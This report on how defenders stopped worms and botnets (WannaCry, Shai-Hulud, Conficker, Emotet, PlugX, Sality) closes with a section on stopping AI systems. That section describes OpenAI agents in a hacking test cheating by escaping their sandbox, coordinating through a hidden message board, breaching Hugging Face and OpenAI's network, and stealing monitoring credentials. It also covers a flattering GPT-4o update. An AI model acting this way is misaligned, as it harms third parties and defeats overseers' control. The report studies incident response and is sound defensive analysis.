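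Marcus Hutchins describes the day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The attack began at about 8 a.m. UTC. Hutchins came back from lunch at about 1:30 p.m. UTC (2:30 p.m. British time) and got a copy of the program. It tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered the address and pointed it to a sinkhole, a server that receives messages from infected computers. He did this routinely to count infections and had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year.

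Each new copy of WannaCry tried to connect to the address before doing anything else. If the connection succeeded, it shut down. Otherwise, it encrypted the files and looked for other machines to infect. Hutchins had registered the address by 6:23 p.m. British time, so the attack stopped between five and a half and nine and a half hours after it began.

An employee read the code and at first concluded that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Hutchins tested this by running the program twice. It did nothing when it could reach the address, and it encrypted his test machine when he blocked the connection. The episode shows that changing something in an unknown program is dangerous, because if this one had been designed differently, registering the address could have caused harm.

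Researchers disagree about why the check was there. It may have been a kill switch for the attackers' own use in case they lost control of the worm. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to stop researchers from studying the worm, and Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* also describes this as more likely. Security researchers often run malware in a sealed test environment, or sandbox. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist, so a reply from an unregistered address would suggest that the program was in a sandbox. Another malicious program, Necurs, used the trick more safely by checking five random addresses, which nobody could register in advance.

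Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register the address, because researchers do this so often. On that view, the registration itself was less lucky than its effect.

The stop did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, as DW's *Spread of global cyberattack curbed* (2017) pointed out the next day. It also failed on any computer that could not reach the address, including computers whose administrators had blocked the address as suspicious. Britain's cybersecurity agency helped make sure that nobody mistook the sinkhole for a criminal server. The sinkhole also had to stay online, and on the first afternoon it came close to its maximum load, partly because of traffic from a botnet that Hutchins had redirected the week before.

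Other people could also change the address or remove the check. Two new versions appeared on 14 May. One had a different address, which another researcher registered that day. The other could spread but could not encrypt files because part of it was damaged. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported registering another version's address, which was receiving about one connection a second. Only a Windows update removed the flaw that all these versions used.

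### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. Unlike Slammer, it could not jump directly from one machine to another. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, which are codes that let a program log in. If it found an npm token, it added itself to that person's packages and published them as updates. Almost every new infection therefore had to pass through npm, which one company, GitHub, controlled.

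According to Krebs on Security (2025), the worm altered its first package at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September and had infected at least 187 packages by 16 September. By then one researcher had seen no new infections for about six hours, though he warned that a single accidental installation could restart the spread. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says the company learned of the attack on 14 September, removed more than 500 packages, and blocked uploads that carried signs of the worm. The upload block was a content filter of the kind the San Diego team had simulated, but here one registry could apply it to every upload.

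A new version of the worm appeared on 24 November. It could alter up to 100 of a victim's packages instead of 20, and it ran before an infected package had finished installing. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages across 1,092 versions, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The last infected package Datadog saw was published at 6 p.m. UTC, about 14 hours after the first known one.

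Two of the affected organisations published detailed timelines. AsyncAPI is an open-source project, and Postman makes tools for software developers.

| Infected packages | Published (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncAPI's | 03:59 | 11:46 | 7 h 47 min |
| 13 of Postman's | 05:00 | 10:11 | 5 h 11 min |
| Postman's other 4 | 05:00 | 15:58 | 10 h 58 min |

At AsyncAPI, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the infection. An outside researcher reported it at 10:02, six hours after the first infected version appeared. Padhy writes in *Shai-Hulud* that the team cancelled its npm tokens at 10:42 and told npm's security staff at 10:58. npm's staff removed the packages 48 minutes later. The team could not remove them itself, because npm does not let maintainers delete a package that other packages depend on.

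The same rule limited what Postman could delete. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (Chehab, 2025) reports that Postman deleted 13 packages itself but could only attach a warning to the other four and ask npm for help. Those four stayed available for almost six more hours. The rule keeps maintainers from breaking other people's software by deleting a package, but in an emergency it left the maintainers waiting for npm's staff.

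GitHub could remove packages faster if its software did so without human approval. It already scans every new version, but a person confirms each detection before the company acts. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub says that even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. A short automatic hold would do less damage than a deletion, just as a five-second trading pause does less damage than closing the market.

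Defenders had to cancel stolen tokens to stop the worm from spreading, but doing so could make a newly infected computer more likely to lose its data. If a copy of the worm could find no working token for either npm or GitHub, it tried to delete all the user's files.

### Copies left after the registry clean-up

The worm also used its victims' GitHub accounts to publish stolen passwords in new public repositories (online project folders). Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports more than 25,000 of these on the first day. The daily count then fell sharply, but 100 to 200 new ones still appeared every day for a month after the clean-up.

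More than 90% of these later leaks came from an infected AsyncAPI add-on for a code editor. The add-on's store had withdrawn the infected version, 1.0.1, and gone back to 1.0.0, which protected new users. But computers that already had 1.0.1 kept running it, because editors install an update only if it has a higher version number. On 24 December, after Wiz reported the problem, AsyncAPI published a clean version numbered 1.1.0. Editors installed it automatically, and within five days the leaks had dropped to a handful a day.

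About 5% of the later leaks came from companies' private copies of the registry and from packages stored on their own machines. GitHub's deletions did not reach these copies. Conficker, an earlier worm, similarly remained on many computers for years after defenders cut off its controllers.

Stolen passwords were harder to deal with, because they keep working after the worm has gone. By late December, organisations had cancelled more than 90% of the leaked npm and GitHub tokens but only about half of the passwords for cloud services. On 25 December Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, reported thefts of $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. The company later said with "high confidence" that the thefts were probably linked to the November worm.

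GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that attackers could save stolen tokens and start a new outbreak weeks or months later. Microsoft has since found a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud in more than 400 packages.

In 2026 GitHub changed npm to slow such worms down. According to GitHub (2026), npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default, and maintainers can choose to require a person to approve an update before it goes public. GitHub's automatic update tool also waits three days before suggesting a new release, except for security fixes. These measures lower *β* in the growth equation, which gives defenders more time to notice an outbreak before it gets large.

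### What ended each outbreak

| Worm | What mainly ended the spread | Time from release |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Administrators isolated and repaired their machines | First published repair after 13 hours |
| Code Red, 2001 | A date set in its own code paused the spread until 1 August | About 14 hours |
| Slammer, 2003 | It ran out of targets | About 10 minutes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A researcher registered the address it checked | 5½ to 9½ hours |
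| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Maintainers and npm removed infected packages | About 14 hours |

Defenders did best when every copy of a program depended on something they could control. WannaCry had such a chokepoint only because it was written to use a single fixed address, and defenders were lucky to find it on the first day. Shai-Hulud's chokepoint was built into how it spread, since it had to publish packages to reach new victims. The defenders of 1988 had no chokepoint, but they were lucky that the worm slowed machines enough for people to notice it.

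The times also depend on how fast each worm spread. In November 2025 the people running the registry needed hours to remove infected packages, which would have been too slow to contain Slammer. They could still limit Shai-Hulud because it spread only when a person or an automated build system installed an infected package. An AI system that copied itself would be easier to contain if every copy depended on a service that defenders could shut off, and if it spread slowly enough for them to do so.

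## Taking down botnets, and why they return

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a controller commands remotely and may use to send spam, steal passwords or install other criminals' malware. Police can rarely reach the computers themselves, so in a takedown they usually seize or disable the servers and internet addresses that carry the controller's orders. The computers stop receiving orders but stay infected, and some of the largest botnets have come back within a year.

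### How a botnet receives its orders

The simplest botnets use a fixed server. One variant of PlugX, a spying program that spreads through USB drives, had a single server's IP address written into its code. Whoever controls that address can send commands to every infected machine that connects to it. Defenders can shut the server down or turn it into a sinkhole to see how many machines are infected and roughly where they are.

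Careful operators give their botnet a fallback in case it loses its control servers. In November 2008 internet providers disconnected the servers that controlled Srizbi, a botnet that sent billions of spam e-mails a day. According to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, the infected machines were programmed to look next for four generated domain names, which changed every 72 hours. FireEye, a security company, registered the names for several weeks so that the operators could not.

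Generated domain names look random, but every infected machine works out the same list from the same formula. Once researchers have extracted the formula from the malware, they can calculate future lists. They can then register the names in advance and point them to a sinkhole, or ask domain registries to block them.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of other infected machines and exchanges orders and updates with them, so defenders have no central server to seize. In Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, each list holds 128 entries. Defenders can poison these lists by replacing the real entries with addresses that they control or that lead nowhere. To cut off the whole botnet, they have to do this on nearly every machine, because a few intact lists may be enough to reconnect the rest.

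### Conficker and its 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Each day, infected machines tried to connect to 250 generated domain names under eight top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org). Defenders had to block all 250 because the operators could send an order by registering any one of them.

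Researchers began by buying the domain names themselves. With two versions of the worm in circulation, they needed 500 names a day, which would have cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm survived (CircleID (2009)). In January 2009 they formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

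On 4 March investigators discovered a version of Conficker that would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, starting on 1 April (Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009)). The group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them, according to the Conficker Working Group (2010). Most of the top-level domains were national ones, such as .in for India. SecurityWeek reported that their registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and that local laws sometimes made blocking difficult.

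The larger number also left much less room for error. Suppose defenders overlook one name in every 10,000 (an invented rate). The chance that they block all *n* names on a given day is:

*(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*

With 250 names, defenders would miss none on 97.5% of days. With 50,000, they would miss five on an average day and at least one on more than 99% of days. The operators would still have to find a missed name and register it before anyone noticed.

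The group blocked most of the names, but small errors twice in March let the operators reach part of the botnet and install the new version. That version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, which blocking domains could not prevent. On 9 April, the machines running it received another update, which advertised fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

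The Working Group sees keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet as its greatest success. The April update shows that the group only partly succeeded. But the operators later abandoned Conficker, and the feared large-scale attack never came.

### How fast infected machines disappear

Machines infected with Conficker kept trying to contact the domain names the worm generated, but connected to sinkholes instead. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly 62 countries got rid of the infection.

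The team measured infections by the average number of internet addresses per hour, because many providers regularly give their customers new addresses. A German customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. A count over a whole week would therefore be much higher in Germany for the same number of infected machines. The team also discarded readings from times when sinkholes had been offline, and divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers.

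Infections in each country grew, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage a week. The last phase follows the equation for exponential decay:

*infected machines = peak × e^(−γt)*

Here *t* is the number of weeks since the peak, and *γ* is the rate of clean-up. In the median country *γ* was 0.009 a week, a fall of 37% a year. The half-life, or the time in which the number of infected machines halves, was therefore:

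*half-life = ln 2 ÷ γ ≈ 0.69 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 77 weeks*

At that rate, it takes almost ten years to clean 99% of the machines. The half-life was more than two and a half years in the slowest countries and less than a year in the fastest.

Infections also didn't begin to decline until around the end of 2010, well over a year after the Working Group had cut most of the botnet off from its operators. Conficker could copy itself without their commands, so it kept infecting unprotected machines until few were left. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

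### Whether national clean-up centres helped

Several governments and industry groups set up centres to speed up the work. Germany's centre, which opened in 2010, identified infected customers, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar programmes.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker disappeared faster in these countries. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would occur by chance more than half the time (*p* = 0.54). With so few countries running a centre, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker took place before the centre opened. Even so, a large benefit would probably have been visible.

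The German and Dutch programmes passed Conficker data on to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer had a controller and seemed harmless. Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the team that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

Leaving the machines alone was risky, because a computer vulnerable to Conficker was often vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole over six weeks. Computers' addresses change, which may distort that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%.

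Wealth and software explained more of the difference between countries than the centres did. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, after adjusting for their general level of computer development. Users of pirated Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default on every machine, even those with unlicensed software, which would also reach people who never read a warning.

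### Why some botnets stop shrinking

Steady decay leads to zero only if nobody catches the malware again. If *n* machines a week become infected and clean-up removes a share *γ* of all infected machines, the number settles at:

*remainder = n ÷ γ*

A hypothetical botnet of 100,000 machines, with Conficker's median clean-up rate and 90 new infections a week, would never fall below 10,000 machines, because at that size new infections offset clean-ups. Only the number above 10,000 halves every 77 weeks, so the botnet would still have 55,000 machines after the first 77 weeks and just under 11,000 after ten years.

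Conficker infections had not levelled off by 2014, but Mozi infections apparently have. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the infected machines a file that removed the malware. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day over ten months in 2025, with no overall decline. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. Those studies used different methods, so we cannot tell from the figures precisely how much the removal file achieved.

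Half of the Mozi botnet's individual infections lasted less than 10.5 hours. But each infected device carries a copy of the malware and distributes it to others, so new infections replace the old ones without any central server. In one Pakistani provider's network, the number of infected addresses jumped from 4 to 1,014 in the autumn of 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected old devices that no longer received security updates.

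A few long-lived devices keep the network connected. Mozi keeps a device on its peer lists as long as the device answers, so the most reliable devices end up on more and more lists. The team found 83 that were active throughout the period when it collected peer lists. They made up 0.02% of the network but appeared at some point on the lists of 71% of the other devices. Cleaning or blocking those 83 could do far more to disconnect Mozi than cleaning the same number at random.

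Devices infected with Mozi also still run the old commands. Many try to report to a web address that is registered but seems to be offline. The original operators could therefore revive the botnet, although the researchers saw no new commands or versions of the malware.

### Emotet's return

Emotet shows that a botnet can come back even after police have cut off its controller and removed the malware. It began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold access to infected machines to other gangs, which installed malware such as the Ryuk ransomware.

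In January 2021 police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's network of several hundred servers and redirected infected computers to servers under police control (Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021)). According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file they had written. Infected computers then downloaded the file during one of Emotet's scheduled updates, so police did not need to break into them.

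The police file kept Emotet's operators from contacting the machines and was set to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock. German police waited those three months to collect evidence and identify infected systems, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. They also wanted owners to clean their machines fully, since Emotet might have installed other programs. Deleting Emotet immediately would have removed the clearest sign that a machine needed checking.

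SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that about a million machines received the uninstaller. Investigators had earlier identified about 1.6 million infected addresses over more than nine months of records, but some machines had probably changed address or lost the infection by then.

Emotet returned in mid-November, less than ten months after the takedown. Luca Ebach, a security researcher, noticed that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled (The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021)). Cisco Talos confirmed that the command to install it came from TrickBot's servers. The new Emotet was small at first and not yet sending spam, but its network of control servers soon almost doubled, according to ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost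 doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021).

Police had arrested two people during the takedown (HKCERT (2021)). The remaining operators still had Emotet's code and their contacts with other gangs, so they could rent new servers and ask for help finding new victims.

Microsoft announced in October 2020 that it had disrupted the TrickBot botnet, but TrickBot was back by July 2021 (SiliconANGLE (2021)). Emotet had often installed TrickBot before the takedowns, and the file police used to remove Emotet deliberately left other malware alone, so machines cleaned of Emotet could still have TrickBot on them. Emotet had also distributed QakBot. In 2023 the FBI took over QakBot's control network and sent infected machines an uninstaller, but new versions appeared within months.

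Criminal groups that sell each other access to their victims' computers can restore a partner's botnet after a takedown. Police could make this harder by taking down several related botnets at once.

### Permission to change strangers' computers

Defenders can often clean an infected machine long before they have permission to do so. The PlugX operation, which ended in January 2025, took about 16 months from the discovery of the server to the last deletion in the United States.

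| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sekoia, a French security company, found the control server |
| By July 2024 | French police had taken control of it |
| 28 August 2024 | A US court issued the first warrant |
| December 2024 | The FBI applied for a ninth warrant |
| 3 January 2025 | The last warrant expired |

The PlugX malware already had a command that made it delete itself, and Sekoia realised that it could send this command to infected machines around the world. But the company worried about the legal consequences and left the decision to each country's authorities (The Record). The machines belonged to people who had not agreed to any change and usually did not know they had PlugX.

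The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which an agent submitted for the ninth warrant, sets out the FBI's legal basis. A US federal rule lets a judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers outside their own district if the damaged computers are in at least five districts. Without that rule, investigators might have needed a separate warrant for each district, and they could not know in advance where every machine was.

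The warrant allowed the FBI to get each infected machine's IP address and command PlugX to delete its own files and startup settings. It did not allow agents to copy the owner's documents or change other software. The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it did not affect legitimate files. The researcher who stopped WannaCry could run the equivalent test only after registering the worm's domain name.

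Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI needed several because it could send the command only when an infected machine was switched on and contacted the server. The court also let agents delay telling the owners until 11 January 2025, since publicity could have prompted the hackers to alter PlugX on machines the FBI had not yet reached. Agents then notified the owners through their internet providers.

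The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but many of them probably belonged to the same machines at different times, so the two figures don't show what share of infected machines the FBI missed. The Conficker researchers faced the same problem.

Outside the United States, each government had to make its own decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the malware, and 10 did so. Sekoia built a website in only a week that let officials choose networks and start the deletion. The server sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of almost 11 per address. Some of these probably went to different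 machines on the same network, and others to machines that had been reinfected from a USB drive.

Sekoia had also developed a method that could clean USB drives connected to an infected machine, but it required running new code on the owner's computer. Most countries chose the simpler command, which was less intrusive but left PlugX on the drives. Even the stronger method could not clean drives that were unplugged, and SecurityWeek warned that the worm might never disappear completely.

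Some lawyers and researchers object to police changing private computers without asking the owners. A mistake could damage thousands of machines at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, and the owners would not know whom to blame. The case for acting is that an infected computer also endangers other people, and warnings alone often fail, as Conficker showed. PlugX was a relatively easy case because the malware had its own narrow, testable delete command. The objection is stronger when police have to write and run new code, as they did with Emotet.

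National borders complicate even a well-planned operation. In its affidavit on the Emotet takedown, the FBI stressed that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the files on servers abroad. A court could more easily stop an AI model running on its developer's own servers, because it could order the developer to shut the model down.

### Takedowns in 2026

On 31 August 2026 police and security companies took down Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had operated for 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it had infected more than 11 million devices. CrowdStrike interfered with the lists that infected machines kept of one another, which permanently cut those machines off from the botnet. Police in several countries also seized the domain names Sality used.

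Sality had no central server that defenders could redirect to a sinkhole, so the team first had to take apart the program's communication system. A CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takedown (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Europol dates the start of the police work to 2017, so preparations took about nine years.

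The operation cut off more than 15,000 infected machines, out of the 11 million that Sality had infected over the years. Most of the earlier victims had presumably already replaced or repaired their computers. The takedown ended the operator's control over the remaining machines but did not remove the malware from them. Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, is now working with internet providers to find the owners, which CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes as the longer task.

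Ten weeks later, authorities from nine countries acted against Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC at the same time (Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Ransomware gangs used these three kinds of malware to get into company networks. The action was part of Operation Endgame, a continuing international campaign against such services. Acting against several suppliers together makes it harder for one to rebuild another, the way TrickBot rebuilt Emotet.

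The Gootloader malware spread through hacked websites that appeared high in search results. It had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and played a part in ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims, who lost about $28.8 million (Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026)). With court authorisation, US agents removed the malware from more than 100 servers. Across all participating countries, investigators seized 218 domain names and cleaned 681 websites, according to the Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

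These figures measure police activity rather than any decline in attacks. Better evidence would be how many infected machines still contact a sinkhole each week, or how many new victims there are over the following year. Emotet's record suggests waiting at least ten months before calling either operation a lasting success.

### Silencing the controller, cleaning the machines and arresting the operators

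Officials use words such as "dismantled" whether they have cut the operators off from the infected machines, removed the malware from those machines, or arrested the people responsible. The table shows how far they had achieved each of these results in four of the cases.

| Botnet | Controller cut off | Machines cleaned | Operators arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Mostly, in early 2009 | Nearly a million still infected after six years | Several people linked to the fake antivirus scheme, in 2011 |
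| Emotet | January 2021 | About a million received the uninstaller in April 2021 | Two people, but the botnet returned |
| PlugX variant | By July 2024 | About 4,258 US computers and networks, plus machines in ten other countries | None reported; the FBI was still investigating |
| Sality | August 2026 | Clean-up had only begun | Officials did not name the operator |

Cutting off a botnet's controller stops new orders, usually within days, but does not necessarily stop the malware. Conficker kept spreading without orders, and Mozi still does. If the cutoff depends on a sinkhole or registered domain names, someone has to maintain it for as long as infected machines remain. For Conficker, that meant years of work and expense after the public had lost interest.

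Cleaning infected machines protects their owners and keeps the botnet's operators from easily regaining control of them. But the operators can still infect other machines, which is how Emotet returned. Arrests can reduce their ability to do this, but don't clean computers that are already infected. Conficker was already declining before the 2011 arrests, and Asghari and colleagues found no reason to attribute its decline to the arrests.

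The right order of steps depends on what the malware can do without its operators. If it waits for instructions, police should usually cut off the controller first and then take time to identify victims, as they did with Emotet. If it spreads or does damage by itself, every week spent gathering evidence allows more harm, so defenders need to start cleaning machines immediately.

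## How AI systems have been stopped or withdrawn so far

AI developers have mostly withdrawn models as ordinary product decisions, at times they chose. But in July 2026 OpenAI faced an emergency when a group of its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. More than ten days passed before an alarm led OpenAI to stop them, although its staff had seen agents misbehave weeks earlier.

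### Withdrawing a model that people use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days. This was about as easy as a rollback can be, because OpenAI ran every copy itself and had an earlier version that worked. Noticing the fault was harder, because flattery does not trigger an alert as a crash does.

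That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether when it introduced GPT-5. Many users were attached to the older model and protested, so OpenAI brought it back and retired it later. The company could easily switch the model off, but it had underestimated how much some people relied on it.

Institutions can depend on a model too. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after a dispute with the company over military uses. The order allowed a phase-out period, so agencies could keep running Claude while they looked for a replacement. A phase-out spares users a sudden gap, but a harmful model could keep doing harm until the last agency had switched. Because the order arose from a dispute rather than a malfunction, it is weak evidence of how fast agencies could drop Claude in an emergency.

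### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. The agents worked in a closed test environment, with some of the usual safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could see their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test worked.

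The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% were copies of an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

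The times below come from OpenAI's August technical report and from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue |
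| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert went off at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |
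| 29 July | OpenAI shut down a copy of the research model's family that it had missed |

These times give the following delays for OpenAI:

| Stage | Measured from | Measured to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First action, 9 July | Alert, 19 July | 10 days 9 h 35 min |
| Diagnosing and deciding | Alert, 19 July | First runs stopped, 19 July | 5 h 34 min |
| Reaching every copy | First runs stopped, 19 July | Missed copy shut down, 29 July | About 10 days |

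The agents went unnoticed for 98% of the time between their first action and the moment OpenAI began to stop them. They spent the first two days mostly preparing on other systems. According to OpenAI, they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. Even after that, they went unnoticed for more than eight days.

### How Hugging Face shut the agents out

Hugging Face was much faster than OpenAI, but by its count the agents were still active for almost four and a half days. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the alerts had too low a priority, so staff did not connect them during the attack. Much of the activity also fell on a weekend. An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts eventually connected the signals.

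Staff then fixed the weaknesses, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They also cut network access and asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove the agents from a customer's workspace, which the agents were using as a base. Some agents did not realise they were locked out. Wijk and colleagues describe one that took the errors as a sign of an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. Another told the rest of the group that a stolen password no longer worked.

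Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face estimates that AI did in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and it advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an emergency. Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem in 2019, when security rules blocked their access to the controls they needed.

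Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems, but it could not switch them off. It did not know which model they ran on or who was running it. The agents therefore continued elsewhere, and between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's internal network.

A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already been stopped by accident, all at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process, which they did not identify, probably killed them, since the agents had not been expecting to run out of computing budget together.

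The attack slowed but did not end. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, there were 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The remaining agents kept going for more than 36 hours after the others stopped, and in that time downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code, one of the most serious things the group did. The partial stop had removed the leaders, but the remaining agents could still use the access and notes the group had already gathered.

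### Why earlier warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI had found parts of the problem well before the attack. In late May, 54 days before the company began stopping the runs, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the message board was.

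On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board to move through the network. The on-call team still advised that nobody needed to stop the run, perhaps because signs of hacking seemed normal during a hacking test.

The agents then caused so much traffic on an internal service that it went down late on 4 July. An investigation then found that they had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness it had found and built a fresh copy. This also wiped the message board as a side effect. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI paused several evaluations during the work and approved a restart on 7 July.

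OpenAI believed it had solved the problem (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). But agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and set up a new message board later that day.

Stopping first and looking for the cause afterwards is usually good practice, and OpenAI did roughly that on 5 July. But it mistakenly restarted before it understood why the agents had behaved this way. Repairing the service would have been enough if a bug in an ordinary program had broken it. But these agents were looking for a way around the rules, and when OpenAI closed one route they found another. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while the first message board existed.

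OpenAI blames the slow response partly on how it divided the work. Misbehaving agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and recognising the problem could require knowledge from several specialist teams. A security engineer could repair a compromised service without knowing that another team had seen agents message each other in May.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. The agents often described openly what they were doing. One wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent told it to.

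The late-May warning was apparently not the only one that went no further. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

The decision to stop an AI system may depend as much on who suffered the damage as on who knew about it. OpenAI opened an incident in early July after the agents crashed one of its own services, and it stopped the runs on 19 July after the agents attacked its network. The intrusion at Hugging Face did not disrupt ChatGPT or affect OpenAI's customers, so it broke nothing that OpenAI's engineers would have been monitoring.

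### Stopping the runs at OpenAI

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual requests from accounts connected with the service the agents had attacked before. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. Meanwhile the agents took over one of the machines underlying the test environment and created a new administrator account. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to keep the tool from detecting it, so each hour of investigation could have made the agents harder to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also describes this second breach.

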